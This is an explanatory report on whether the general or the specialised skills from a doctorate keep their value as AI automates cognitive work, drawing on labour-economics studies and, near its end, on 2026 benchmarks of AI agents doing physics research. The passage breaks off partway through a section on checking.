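# General training and narrow specialisation for graduate-trained workers as AI automates cognitive work

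## What is general and what is specialised in a doctoral training?

A research doctorate is the highest degree universities award, and candidates earn it through several years of original research. The training teaches technical skills, such as one simulation method, that are useful in a narrow line of work. It is also supposed to teach skills that are useful in many lines of work: rigour, the ability to learn, and an intuition for which approach to a problem will succeed. Only a small proportion of doctoral graduates now enter academia, according to *About Postgraduate Research*, a page by the UK Council for Graduate Education (UKCGE). The rest have to find work elsewhere with some mixture of the two kinds of skill, and AI now does a growing share of the technical work.

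Economists use the term human capital for the skills and knowledge that make a person more productive and so earn a return. A doctorate is an investment in human capital, in which the student gives up income now for higher income later. Whether that investment continues to pay off when machines can do much of what the student learned depends on which parts of the training are general, and a skill can be general in more than one sense.

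### Training for many employers and training for one

The economist Gary Becker drew the standard distinction in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962). General training is useful to many firms, while specific training raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than anywhere else. Machinists trained in the army receive general training because they can also use their skills in steel and aircraft firms. Much of what astronauts and fighter pilots learn is specific because it has little civilian use.

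Whether training is general or specific determines who pays for it. General training is equally valuable to every other firm, so the worker's market wage rises by the full gain in productivity. The firm that provides the training keeps none of that gain and has no reason to pay for the training. The trainee pays instead by accepting a lower wage during training, W = MP − C, where MP is what the trainee could produce by simply working and C is the cost of training, including lost output. With specific training, the firm loses its investment if the worker quits, and the worker loses his if he is dismissed, so they share the cost. The training wage is then W = MP − (1 − a)C, where a is the fraction of the return that the firm collects. For fully general training, a is zero.

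A doctoral student living on a stipend fits the case of a = 0 fairly well, though governments and universities often pay part of the cost and then lose the graduate. Becker gave a similar example. The American military paid for much of its pilots' training but did not match civilian wages afterwards, and well over 90 per cent of the country's commercial airline pilots had learned much of their trade in the armed forces. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how private firms recover the cost of training by billing clients for trainees' routine work, which AI can now do.

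### Skills that many employers want and few tasks use

Almost everything in a doctorate is general by Becker's test, which counts the employers who can use a skill. A physicist can take her methods, knowledge and research habits to another university or to a company, and she loses little more than her familiarity with the quirks of one group's equipment. Yet fifty employers may want her skill at simulating electrons in crystals, all for the same task. If a machine takes over that task, all fifty stop paying for the skill at once. To judge how exposed a skill is to automation, one has to count the tasks it is useful for.

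Lazear (2003), *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, shows how a worker can find it hard to change employers even when each of her skills is general. His example is a start-up that sells tax software and needs managers who know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Plenty of firms want each of these skills, but hardly any want all of them in the same proportions. In his model, a worker with amounts A and B of two skills produces λA + (1 − λ)B, where λ is the weight a firm puts on skill A. A physicist with 10 units of simulation skill and 2 of general programming would produce 9.2 in a laboratory with λ = 0.9 but 4.4 in a software company with λ = 0.3. The loss is the difference in weights times the difference in skills, 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. A worker with lopsided skills can therefore lose a lot of output by moving. The loss is larger in a thin labour market, because a worker with few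 offers has to settle for a job that leaves much of what she knows unused.

The physicist has largely task-specific human capital. Gibbons and Waldman (2003), in *Enriching a Theory of Wage and Promotion Dynamics Inside Firms*, used the term for skill that a worker gains by performing particular tasks and that is specific to those tasks rather than to a firm. Promotion can leave this skill unused, since a physicist who becomes head of a research group may hardly work on her code again.

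*How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) measures the distance between occupations by comparing the tasks their workers perform. It combines the German social security records of more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001 with surveys in which employees reported which of nineteen tasks they performed. The distance is zero if workers in two occupations perform the same mix of tasks and one if their tasks don't overlap. In this framework, a worker who changes occupation keeps a fraction of her skill equal to one minus the distance, so a carpenter keeps more by becoming a cabinet maker than by becoming a baker.

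An earlier version of Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) found that, for university graduates, at least 40 per cent of the wage growth that came from accumulating human capital over the first ten years was task-specific. The published version, *How general is human capital?*, attributes up to 52 per cent of overall wage growth to task-specific human capital. Gathmann and Schönberg also estimate that a graduate who loses his job after ten years in an occupation takes a wage cut of about 12 per cent if he finds work in a similar occupation, and about 30 per cent if he has to move to a distant one.

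These estimates cover West German men with any university or technical college degree, and they concern skills learned at work. The task categories are also coarse, such as "teaching" or "repairing", so they would not distinguish two physicists who used different thesis methods. The most common switch among graduates was between engineering and chemistry or physics, which counts as a short move. The study therefore gives good reason to think that technical people can move to neighbouring technical jobs with modest losses, but it cannot show how much a single thesis technique is worth once its task has gone.

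### Three layers of a physics doctorate

A doctoral student predicting how well a new semiconductor crystal conducts electricity might write a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that follows many imaginary electrons through the crystal and draws each collision at random. Knowing how to build and tune that program is her specialised technique. She also needs knowledge of her field, such as how vibrations in a crystal scatter electrons, which published measurements are reliable and which questions are still open. Her broad skills include the habit of checking surprising results. When the program produces a startlingly high conductivity, she halves the time step, sees the effect vanish and throws the result away. She could have acquired that habit in another branch of physics, or perhaps outside physics.

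Official definitions of the degree contain the same layers. The British framework that UKCGE reproduces requires a detailed understanding of research techniques, a substantial body of knowledge at the forefront of a discipline, and a "general ability to conceptualise, design and implement a project". In the United States, the National Academies' *Report Urges Improvements to Graduate Education in STEM Fields* summarises a 2018 report that asked every doctoral programme in science and engineering to give students deep expertise in at least one discipline and enough literacy across disciplines to suggest several approaches to a complex problem.

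Some physicists think the broad layer is the most important thing their training gives them. *The value of a physics education*, a personal essay, argues that the main skill is handling mental models, meaning simplified pictures of how a system behaves. A student who finds that the equations for flowing water fail for electrons around an atomic nucleus learns to switch to another model. The account is appealing, but it rests on the writer's own experience. Moreover, electrons do flow rather like a viscous liquid in very clean graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, so knowing when the fluid model works takes both flexibility of mind and a good deal of solid-state physics. The general and specialised layers are much harder to separate in a person than in a description of their training.

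### Defining the broad skills so that someone could test them

Rigour here means judging correctly which results deserve trust and what to check next. Walsh, Quinn and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying critical thinking*, built a ten-question physics test of a very similar ability, using evidence to decide "what to trust and what to do", and validated it with 5,584 students at 29 institutions. Students read about two groups of physicists who time a mass bouncing on a spring. In theory, plotting the square of the period against the mass gives a straight line through the origin. One group's data fit better with a line that misses the origin. A rigorous reader suspects the theory's hidden assumptions, such as a weightless spring. In early trials after instruction, only 36 per cent of students blamed a limitation of the theoretical model.

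Learning ability is how fast a person improves at a task that is new to them. Gibbons and Waldman write skill gained on the job as θf(x), where x is experience, f rises with experience at a slowing rate, and θ is the person's ability to learn. Someone with twice the θ gains twice as much skill from the same year of experience. To test learning ability, one would give people with equal prior knowledge the same unfamiliar task and compare how fast they improve. Learning ability is different from how much they know at the start or how well they did on old material.

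Intuition is the hardest of the three to define, but research on expertise offers a usable account. *A framework of generating explanation for conceptual understanding* summarises this research: experts infer a problem's underlying structure from its surface features and use that structure to form a plan. An examiner could test this by showing people unfamiliar problems, asking before any calculation what kind of problem each one is and which approach will work, and scoring the guesses against the eventual solutions. Intuition and rigour together make up most of judgement, which means choosing which problem to work on, which approach to try and which result to believe.

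A skill can meet any of these definitions without being broad. Walsh and colleagues set their test within physics because they think critical thinking depends on subject knowledge. *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020) reports interviews with several dozen experts from many fields, who all drew on the same set of 29 decisions when solving real problems. They made those decisions using "predictive frameworks", which are discipline-specific ways of organising knowledge. This evidence suggests that the set of decisions is general, but that making them well depends at least partly on specialised knowledge. A separate empirical literature examines whether enough of the skill carries over to a new field to earn a return there.

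### Why doctorates became narrower

The economist Benjamin Jones uses what he calls the burden of knowledge to explain why doctoral students do not learn more widely, even if breadth is useful. Each generation has to learn its way to the frontier of a science, and each discovery moves that frontier further away. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) argues that researchers respond both by studying for longer and by mastering a smaller area.

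Jones's evidence comes from American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and the average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. Specialisation is harder to observe, so Jones measured the chance that an inventor working alone changes technological field between one patent and the next. By that measure, specialisation increased by about 6 per cent per decade. The combination makes the argument persuasive. If the frontier of knowledge had stayed where it was, longer study should have produced people with broader expertise. Longer study together with narrower expertise suggests that there is more to learn.

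In Jones's model, the amount of study a person needs depends on b × D, where b is the breadth of the area they master and D is the depth of knowledge in it. If D doubles and the person studies no more than before, b halves. Fields differ greatly in depth, but the patents show that training takes about as long in most of them. In 31 of 36 technological categories, the average inventor first patented at 29. Where knowledge ran deeper, expertise was narrower and teams were larger. Jones explains this by career choice. People avoid fields where the training would not pay off, until rewards even out across fields, and they adjust to greater depth by mastering a narrower area.

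Patents are an imperfect guide to doctorates, and Jones's sample of inventors with known ages was not random. But he also cites evidence that the age at which people complete doctorates rose across all major fields between 1967 and 1986, because they spent longer in their programmes. On his account, students had to specialise narrowly to reach the frontier, and few would have chosen to do so for its own sake. He allowed that the burden could lighten if a scientific revolution simplified a field or if people found faster ways to pass knowledge on. A machine that supplies technical detail on demand might have a similar effect, provided its user can still tell when the detail is wrong.

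### What it means for a skill to keep its value

People who argue about whether doctoral skills will hold their value often mean different things by "value". Some mean absolute pay, which is what a worker's salary can buy after inflation. Others mean the wage premium, the percentage by which her pay exceeds that of a comparison group, such as people who stopped at a bachelor's degree. Economists who discuss skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, are talking about relative pay. A student choosing a career may care more about the chance of finding a job that uses the training at all.

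A physicist's pay, her premium over a bachelor's graduate and the number of posts for physicists can move in different directions. If she earns 100,000 dollars a year and the bachelor's graduate earns 80,000, her premium is 25 per cent. If AI raises their pay to 110,000 and 99,000, she earns more but her premium falls to 11 per cent. If employers also cut the number of physicists' posts by a third, the average salary of those who still hold one may not change, and salary figures would not show the loss. In the thin markets Lazear describes, pay for a narrow speciality can likewise hold steady while the number of employers who want it falls to a handful.

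### Selection

Selection complicates every comparison of doctorate holders with other people, because part of a group's success comes from who entered the training and not from what it taught. Becker listed the fact that abler people get more education among those his theory should explain. Suppose doctorate holders earn 30 per cent more than bachelor's graduates, but the same people would have earned 20 per cent more without the degree. Then the doctorate added only ten points, and we can't tell this from salary tables alone. Gibbons and Waldman have the same difficulty with learning ability, θ. In their model, more schooling goes with a higher θ, and they leave open whether schooling teaches people to learn or quick learners stay in school.

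An employer who hires physicists mainly because the degree identifies clever and persistent people may keep paying them well even after AI has taken over every technique in the thesis. High pay would then be poor evidence that doctoral training teaches durable broad skills. It would also be a poor reason to enrol, since a clever and persistent student has those qualities before she starts.

Selection also happens after the degree, when people choose where to work. Gathmann and Schönberg worried that workers who move to distant occupations might be weaker ones whom nobody in a similar occupation would hire. As one check, they looked at workers who lost their jobs when a whole plant closed. Task-specific skill still mattered for these workers' wages, but even they had some choice about where they went next. For physicists, the bias may well be in the opposite direction. Those who leave for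 finance or software are disproportionately people who expected to do well there, so their salaries probably overstate what a randomly chosen physicist would earn by making the same move.

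## Did earlier technical change reward broad or narrow training?

Computers spread through American workplaces from the early 1980s, and for about two decades university graduates' pay rose relative to everyone else's. Economists have studied this period closely, but most compared workers by level of schooling and said little about what they had studied. Very few separated people with PhDs from other graduates, so their findings on broad and narrow training apply to people with PhDs only indirectly.

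### A race between education and technology

The standard account of skill-biased technical change goes back to Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy, who in 1992 modelled an economy with two kinds of worker, college graduates (H) and everyone else (L). Their relative wage is

ln(wH/wL) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ) × ln(H/L)

AH and AL are the productivity of graduates and non-graduates. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers replace one group with the other. If σ is 1.4, roughly what Katz and Murphy estimated for the United States, employers raise the ratio of graduates to non-graduates by 1.4 per cent when graduates' relative wage falls by 1 per cent.

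The first term is the effect of technology, and the last is the effect of supply. Suppose graduates earn 50 per cent more than non-graduates. If the ratio of graduates to non-graduates rises by 10 per cent and technology does not change, the premium falls to about 40 per cent. If new technology also raises graduates' relative productivity by 50 per cent, the premium is instead about 57 per cent. Economists call this a race between education and technology because the premium depends on which of the two moves faster.

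The result depends on σ being greater than 1. If σ were below 1, the first term would change sign, and a technology that made graduates more productive would reduce their relative pay, because firms would run short of the non-graduate work needed alongside theirs.

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, credit this framework with explaining a century of changes in the American return to different levels of education, but note that it usually leaves out differences between fields of study. A physicist and a historian each count as one unit of H, so the model cannot distinguish broad training from narrow.

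Daron Acemoglu and David Autor criticised the model on other grounds in 2011. With only two kinds of labour, it could not explain why clerical and factory jobs in the middle of the pay scale disappeared while jobs above and below them grew. They divided work into tasks, so that a machine can take over one task and workers can move to others, which makes breadth of training matter. Autor and Neil Thompson have since built a model in which pay depends on whether the machine takes over a job's expert or inexpert tasks.

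### Education as the ability to adapt

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps had proposed a different reason for the value of education in 1966. They argued that educated people are quicker to put new methods to use, as when better-schooled farmers adopt a new seed before their neighbours do. In their model, the technology that a firm actually uses, A, grows at the rate

Φ(h) × (T − A)/A

where T is the best technology available and Φ(h) is the speed at which people with education h close the gap. If T grows at a steady rate λ, the gap settles at λ/Φ(h).

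Suppose that each year one farmer closes a tenth of the productivity gap with the best available technology, and a better-educated neighbour closes a fifth. If the best technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the neighbour ends up about 9 per cent more productive. If it improves by 4 per cent, the difference is about 17 per cent. If progress stops, both farmers eventually catch up, and the extra education then earns nothing. Theodore Schultz broadened the argument in 1975 to cover anyone who has to reorganise their work when conditions change.

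In the race model, graduates keep their premium for as long as the technology favours them, whereas in Nelson and Phelps's model it lasts only while technology keeps changing, and fades once everyone has adjusted.

Nelson and Phelps did not say whether broad or narrow education makes people adapt faster. Later economists mostly assumed that broad education does. Deming and Noray cite a model by Dirk Krueger and Krishna Kumar in which faster technical change strengthens the case for subsidising general over vocational education. That result depends on the model's assumption that general education makes new technologies easier to learn, which has to be tested against data.

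### Postgraduates and computers

Lindley and Machin (2011), in *Technological changes in the workplace have seen a rise in the demand*, tracked the pay of workers with postgraduate qualifications. Between 1980 and 2009, the share of American workers with such a qualification rose from 7.5 to 13 per cent, and their pay premium over workers with only a bachelor's degree rose from around 14 to just over 30 per cent. In Britain, between 1996 and 2009, the share rose from 4 to 11 per cent and the premium from 6 to 13 per cent. The premiums are adjusted for gender, experience, region and ethnicity.

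An increase in postgraduates should lower their wage premium if nothing else changes. The premium rose, so employers' demand must have grown faster than the supply. In *The Rising Postgraduate Wage Premium* (2016), the same two economists found that demand shifted most towards postgraduates in industries where computer use and investment grew most. They concluded that the main beneficiaries of the computer revolution were people with postgraduate degrees rather than graduates in general.

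A 2006 British survey gives mixed evidence on whether computers rewarded depth. Lindley and Machin used it to compare the jobs of postgraduates with those of people who had only a bachelor's degree. Postgraduates' jobs required more advanced numeracy and more analysis of complex problems, which are fairly broad skills, but they also required more specialist knowledge. Postgraduates were also far more concentrated in a few occupations. In the United States, five occupations out of 497 accounted for 49 per cent of postgraduates' jobs but only 16 per cent of those held by people with just a bachelor's degree. Licensing probably explains part of this, since a medical degree leads mainly to medicine. Still, the people who gained most from computers were hardly generalists in the sense of working all over the economy.

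Doctorates seem to have shared in the gains. Lindley and Machin found that the premium rose more for doctorates than for master's degrees in both countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Postgraduate premium shows significant rise*. *Staying-on after twenty-one* (Lenton, 2016) separates PhDs from master's degrees in British data for 1993 to 2014 and also finds rising returns to every kind of postgraduate degree. In the United States, *Graduate degrees pay* (Startz, 2026) finds that the premium for doctorates and professional degrees rose and then held steady in recent years, while the premium for master's degrees has been flat for much longer. At age 45, Americans with a doctorate earn about $21,000 a year more than those with only a bachelor's degree.

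Selection could have raised or lowered these premiums without any change in what a degree teaches. As postgraduate study expanded, it drew in people who would once have stopped at a bachelor's degree. If they were among the most able people with a bachelor's degree but less able than earlier postgraduates, average ability fell in both groups, which could have widened or narrowed the gap between them.

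### The weakening of demand after 2000

Graduates' gains may have depended on a temporary rise in demand for cognitive work, meaning managerial, professional and technical jobs. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that this demand began to fall in the United States around 2000. To separate demand from supply, they used labour force surveys from 1980 to 2013 to predict how many people would hold cognitive jobs as the workforce grew older and better educated, assuming that people of a given age, sex and education kept the same mix of jobs as in 1980. Actual employment in cognitive jobs grew faster than predicted until 2000, then stalled while the prediction kept rising.

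Graduates responded by taking clerical and service jobs, displacing people with less schooling, some of whom stopped working altogether. The share of new graduates who started out in professional and managerial jobs rose by more than ten percentage points between the early 1990s and 2000, but all of that gain had disappeared by 2010.

Beaudry and colleagues explain the reversal by treating cognitive work as a form of investment. A firm that adopts computers needs skilled people to redesign its operations around them, then fewer to maintain the new system. Suppose each skilled worker builds one unit of organisational know-how a year and a tenth of the stock decays annually. A firm with a stock of 50 units needs 5 skilled workers to maintain it. If computers make a stock of 100 worthwhile and the firm builds it over five years, it needs 15 skilled workers in the first year and 19 in the fifth.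 Once it has finished, it needs 10, which is twice as many as before computers but just over half the peak.

Spending patterns fit this account fairly well. American investment in information technology grew as a share of GDP from 1960 until 2000 and then declined. The sector that includes management consultancy and computer services employed 17 per cent of young graduates in 1990, about 30 per cent in 2000 and about 24 per cent by the end of the 2000s. If the sector had kept growing as it did in the 1990s, the proportion of young graduates in cognitive jobs would not have fallen.

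Other parts of the argument are less secure. Average pay in cognitive jobs rose by 6 per cent between 2000 and 2010, or by about 2 per cent once Beaudry and colleagues held the mix of age, sex and education constant. They suspect that the workers in these jobs had also improved in ways the survey does not record, and so infer that the price of cognitive skill fell. They also admit that they cannot rule out that the break in 2000 was an unusually large boom between two recessions.

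Deming offered another interpretation in 2017, that employers still wanted skilled people but had come to want a broader mix of skills from them. He found that over the three decades to 2012, American jobs that combined mathematical and social skills grew strongly, while jobs that needed mathematics but little social interaction shrank. Demand for technical skill also picked up again in some areas. Deming and Noray report that the share of STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) job advertisements asking for machine learning or artificial intelligence rose from 3.9 per cent in 2007 to 20.4 per cent in 2019, so firms may have been installing a new round of technology by then.

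The reversal is hard to apply to doctorates because Beaudry and colleagues grouped everyone with a degree together. Graduates' employment in mathematics, science and engineering followed the general pattern, rising until 2000 and then declining or stagnating. But the British postgraduate premium doubled between 1996 and 2009, mostly after the supposed turning point. The American premium for doctorates levelled off, whereas a large fall in demand would have lowered it. A postgraduate degree may have protected people from the downgrading that other graduates experienced, but perhaps also crowded them into the better jobs that remained.

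### How quickly technical skills go out of date

Deming and Noray come closest to testing breadth against narrowness directly, because they measured how fast the content of jobs changes. They used about 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, collected by the firm Burning Glass Technologies. The advertisements listed some 15,000 different skills. For each occupation, they calculated the share of advertisements that listed each skill in each year, then added up the absolute differences between the two years across all skills. For example, if 20 per cent of advertisements for computer scientists listed the programming language Python in 2007 and 80 per cent did in 2019, Python adds 0.6 to the occupation's score (Microeconomic Insights, *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM careers*). The average score across occupations is 3.01.

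Skill turnover was high between 2007 and 2019. When a firm advertised the same occupation in both years, 29 per cent of its 2019 advertisements listed at least one skill that had been absent or rare in 2007. For computer and mathematical jobs the figure was 47 per cent. In computing and engineering, about 41 per cent of advertisements listed new skills, both for beginners and for people with twelve years' experience.

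Deming and Noray then modelled a career as a contest between learning and obsolescence. A worker's earnings in year t are

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where w is the rate of pay in that career, H is the skill learned in school, a is the skill gained each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the career's tasks that are new each year. Take two workers with H = 100 and a = 5. One enters a fast-changing career that pays w = 1.5 and replaces 3 per cent of its tasks a year. The other enters a slow-changing career that pays w = 1 and replaces 1 per cent. They start on 150 and 100. Ten years later they earn about 166 and 136. Both have had a rise, but the technical worker's lead has shrunk from 50 per cent to 22 per cent.

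To test the model, Deming and Noray scored each college subject by how fast the jobs held by its young graduates were changing, then compared earnings at different ages in American census surveys from 2009 to 2017. Graduates of a subject that scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between engineering and history, earned about 50 per cent more at age 24, about 25 per cent more at 34 and 16 per cent more at 50.

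The claim that the early STEM premium halves within a decade comes from this study and holds only for some comparisons. The figures leave out people who studied education, since most of them become teachers on fixed salary scales. With them included, the premium falls from 30 per cent at 24 to 20 per cent at 50. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 57 per cent more than graduates in the comparison subjects early in their careers and 39 per cent more at 50. Most other graduates never quite catch up, so narrow technical training loses part of its lead with age but still pays more on average.

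The decline is tied more to technical jobs than to technical degrees. People who worked in computing or engineering without having studied either subject saw their pay premium fall from nearly 40 per cent to 20 per cent within ten years. Computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other occupations saw their relative pay grow. The share of technical graduates working in computing or engineering fell from 59 per cent at age 26 to 41 per cent at age 50, and nearly all the difference went into management outside STEM. An engineering degree may therefore teach something that stays useful after its techniques are outdated. Employers may also promote the ablest engineers, and the surveys cannot separate these explanations.

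Even within programming, people often replaced obsolete skills quickly. Deming and Noray cite a study by John Horton and Prasanna Tambe of programmers who used Adobe Flash, a tool for animated web pages. After Apple announced that it would no longer support Flash, demand for Flash skills collapsed, but the programmers' wages did not suffer because they soon learned other technical skills.

The pure sciences have a different earnings pattern from the applied ones. Graduates in the life and physical sciences start out behind engineers, and their relative pay rises with age. Part of the reason is that they scatter across many jobs, most of which change slowly. The scores differ noticeably between the jobs that a subject's young graduates hold and the technical occupation that the subject is named after:

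| Field | Jobs held by its young graduates | The technical occupation itself |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 4.06 | 4.80 |
| Engineering | 3.52 | 3.77 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 2.85 | 3.51 |
| Physical sciences | 2.84 | 3.42 |
| Biology and life sciences | 2.76 | 3.54 |

People with doctorates are much more likely than bachelor's graduates to work in the occupation in the right-hand column. By this measure, a research physicist's job changes almost as fast as an engineer's, so the lower figure for physics graduates in general does not apply to research physicists. University and college teachers score only 2.05, but this probably understates how much a physics professor's work changes, because a university advertising a post in condensed matter physics has little reason to list the simulation methods it expects.

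Graduate study also complicates the comparison. Deming and Noray note that pay rises for life and physical science graduates partly because a very high share of them attend graduate school. It rises more slowly for those with only a bachelor's degree. Advanced degrees thus seem to account for some of the late payoff to studying a pure science. But these degrees include medicine as well as physics, and Deming and Noray did not examine doctorates separately.

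Deming and Noray's results on ability fit poorly with Nelson and Phelps's argument. If ability raises earnings because it helps people adapt, able people should gain most where change is fastest. Deming and Noray used scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, a common proxy for academic ability, from surveys that followed the same Americans over time. At age 23, people who scored one standard deviation above average were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average to work in STEM, but by 34 the difference was 1.6 points. High scorers who had studied a STEM subject earned well above equally able graduates in other subjects at 23, but that advantage had disappeared by 34.

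In Deming and Noray's model, quick learners leave fast-changing careers because the skills they learn there lose value faster. In the example above, a skill loses about 26 per cent of its value over ten years in the fast-changing career and about 10 per cent in the slow one. Nelson and Phelps treat ability as the speed of adopting new methods, while Deming and Noray treat it as the speed of building up skills that then lose value. Both processes could be at work. Able engineers in this period could move into slower-changing careers such as management, but they would have less to gain from moving if a technology changed every career at once. In that case, the ability to adapt might matter more than these data suggest.

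The census surveys compare people of different ages in the same years, so a 50-year-old engineer's smaller premium might reflect when she trained. Evidence from earlier decades makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation. Deming and Noray applied a similar measure to newspaper job advertisements and found that the content of STEM jobs changed fastest in the 1980s, when personal computers arrived. In the mid-1970s, young STEM workers earned hardly any more than older ones, after allowing for the normal effect of age on pay. Their relative premium reached 24 per cent in the mid-1980s and fell back to 8 per cent in the late 1990s. Recently trained workers gained when techniques were changing quickly, a pattern that favours new doctorates over people fifteen years older.

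### General and vocational schooling over a working life

Other countries offer a sharper contrast between broad and narrow training, because many of them put teenagers on either an academic or a vocational track. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) used a literacy survey from the mid-1990s to study about 10,600 men in 11 countries with large vocational systems. The researchers expected vocational training to help people find work early in their careers but to lose value faster than general education.

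Selection would distort a simple comparison of academically and vocationally educated men. Hanushek and colleagues looked instead at how the gap between the two groups changes with age. If the kinds of men who enter each track stay the same from one generation to the next, a change in the gap must come from the education itself. In their simplest estimate, the employment rate of generally educated men minus that of vocationally educated men, in percentage points, is

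−6.9 + 0.21 × (age − 16)

Hanushek and colleagues found that people with vocational education were more likely to have a job than those with general education until about age 49, after which the advantage reversed. When they controlled for literacy scores, the reversal came at 54. The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, which rely most on apprenticeships, and absent in countries with little vocational schooling, such as the United States.

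Older manual workers might stop working because their bodies wear out, not because their skills are obsolete. To test this, Hanushek and colleagues took a 2006 German census sample of nearly 119,000 men and dropped occupations in which most workers often have to stand. The pattern remained. Generally educated men's employment rate began 13.6 percentage points below that of vocationally trained men, drew level at age 43 and was 11.5 points higher at 65. Their earnings overtook the other group's much sooner, at around 30.

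The same study also examined Austrian workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed, since they had not chosen to stop working. Blue-collar workers recovered better than white-collar workers below the age of 50 and worse above it. This check is fairly weak because the Austrian records lack information on schooling, so blue-collar status serves as a rough measure of vocational training. In another version of the calculation, the two groups over 50 fared equally.

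An early earnings lead can be worth more than a late one, even if it doesn't last. Discounting future earnings at 3 per cent a year, Hanushek and colleagues found that general education led to higher lifetime earnings than vocational education in Germany (by 24 per cent) and Denmark (by 6 per cent), while vocational education led to 8 per cent higher earnings in Switzerland. They suggest that specific skills stay useful for longer in a slow-growing economy, and Switzerland grew at about half the pace of the other two between 1970 and 2000. Three countries are too few to establish that, but it is what Nelson and Phelps would predict. Generally educated men in the apprenticeship countries were also more likely to receive further training as they aged, so their advantage may come partly from that training and partly from being adaptable to begin with.

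Franziska Hampf and Ludger Woessmann, who also worked on the original study, used a newer international survey in 2017 and again found that vocational training's early advantage reversed later in life. In 2022, Mikko Silliman and Hanna Virtanen compared Finnish applicants who had narrowly gained or narrowly missed a place on the vocational track. Those who got in earned more at least into their mid-thirties, with little sign that their advantage would later reverse. The Finnish comparison deals much better with selection, because applicants on either side of a cut-off are nearly identical. However, it covers only people on the margin between the tracks, and Finland teaches most of its vocational students in schools, a form of training for which the reversal was already less pronounced. The cause of the reversal and the size of the late penalty for specific training therefore remain in doubt.

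A doctoral physicist does not closely resemble either group, because she has had a general education until about age 21 and then something much like an apprenticeship in one technique. Hanushek and colleagues' international sample does not include people with doctorates. Their nearest comparison is among German men with higher education, for whom they counted university degrees as general, and polytechnic and engineering degrees as vocational. The same crossing appeared among these men in 2006, though it was slightly weaker than among men who had only finished secondary school, and it had weakened further by 2012.

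## Which parts of doctoral-level work can AI now do?

As of 2026, AI can do much of the calculation in a physics doctorate, but it still fails at some narrow technical tasks and does well at some tasks considered broad. This only partly supports arguments that broad skills will hold their value, which usually assume that AI takes over narrow technical tasks and leaves the broad ones to people. AI's ability also differs a good deal between the stages of a research project: choosing a problem, calculating or coding, checking, interpreting the result and writing it up.

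### Calculating

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. These agents are language models that can use tools to search the literature and write and run programs. Specialists in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity supplied the problems, each with an answer that nobody could look up or guess. Many specialists took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions, an exercise that supervisors often set for new doctoral students. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would need much longer.

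One problem is, roughly, to work out when information starts to escape from a black string, which is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. The solver has to find an earlier paper on a similar case in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, and write a program that handles the end points, where the equations break down. This took about a day for someone who co-wrote the earlier paper. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other people with the right background would have needed several days.

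The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems without human hints, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two Chinese models that anyone can download solved 27 and 21. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the physicists rechecked, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers agreed with the corrected versions. The one problem it failed, which no other agent solved either, required finding the equation that produced a given curve.

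Chandra and colleagues ran the test only once for each agent, so chance affects the scores a little. An agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent would still solve 49 or more about one time in thirty. More importantly, the test used what the physicists call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with a known technique. Contributors kept their important open questions for their own papers. The test marked only the final answer, so an agent could pass with a flawed argument that happened to end in the right number. *PHYRD* (2026), another benchmark, tests whether AI can derive published results in theoretical physics and then work out what follows under changed conditions. The remaining failures on that benchmark concerned theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra.

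Even so, other tests suggest that AI has nearly mastered well-posed calculation. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers to the leading physics benchmarks and found that the original marking was faulty and that the models' scores were close to the maximum.

### Coding and running experiments

AI companies' records of the tasks their own research staff delegate to agents show much more uneven results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

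The success rate depended heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. They succeeded at only 25 per cent of tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both kinds of task are technical and specialised. An engineer who writes inference code has a narrow skill that AI had mostly not taken over by that autumn.

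These percentages also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. If they mainly delegate tasks they expect to go well, 46 per cent overstates how well agents would do on a random research task. If they delegate harder tasks as their confidence grows, the rise from 23 per cent understates the improvement. A task of a few hours is also a small part of a doctoral project, which takes years and where an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

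### Checking

In *Vibe physics* (2026), Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, through a whole research project that produced a paper in the last two weeks of December 2025. He let himself type instructions but not edit files or paste in his own calculations. He chose the kind of problem he would give a second-year doctoral student, and one he was confident he could solve himself.

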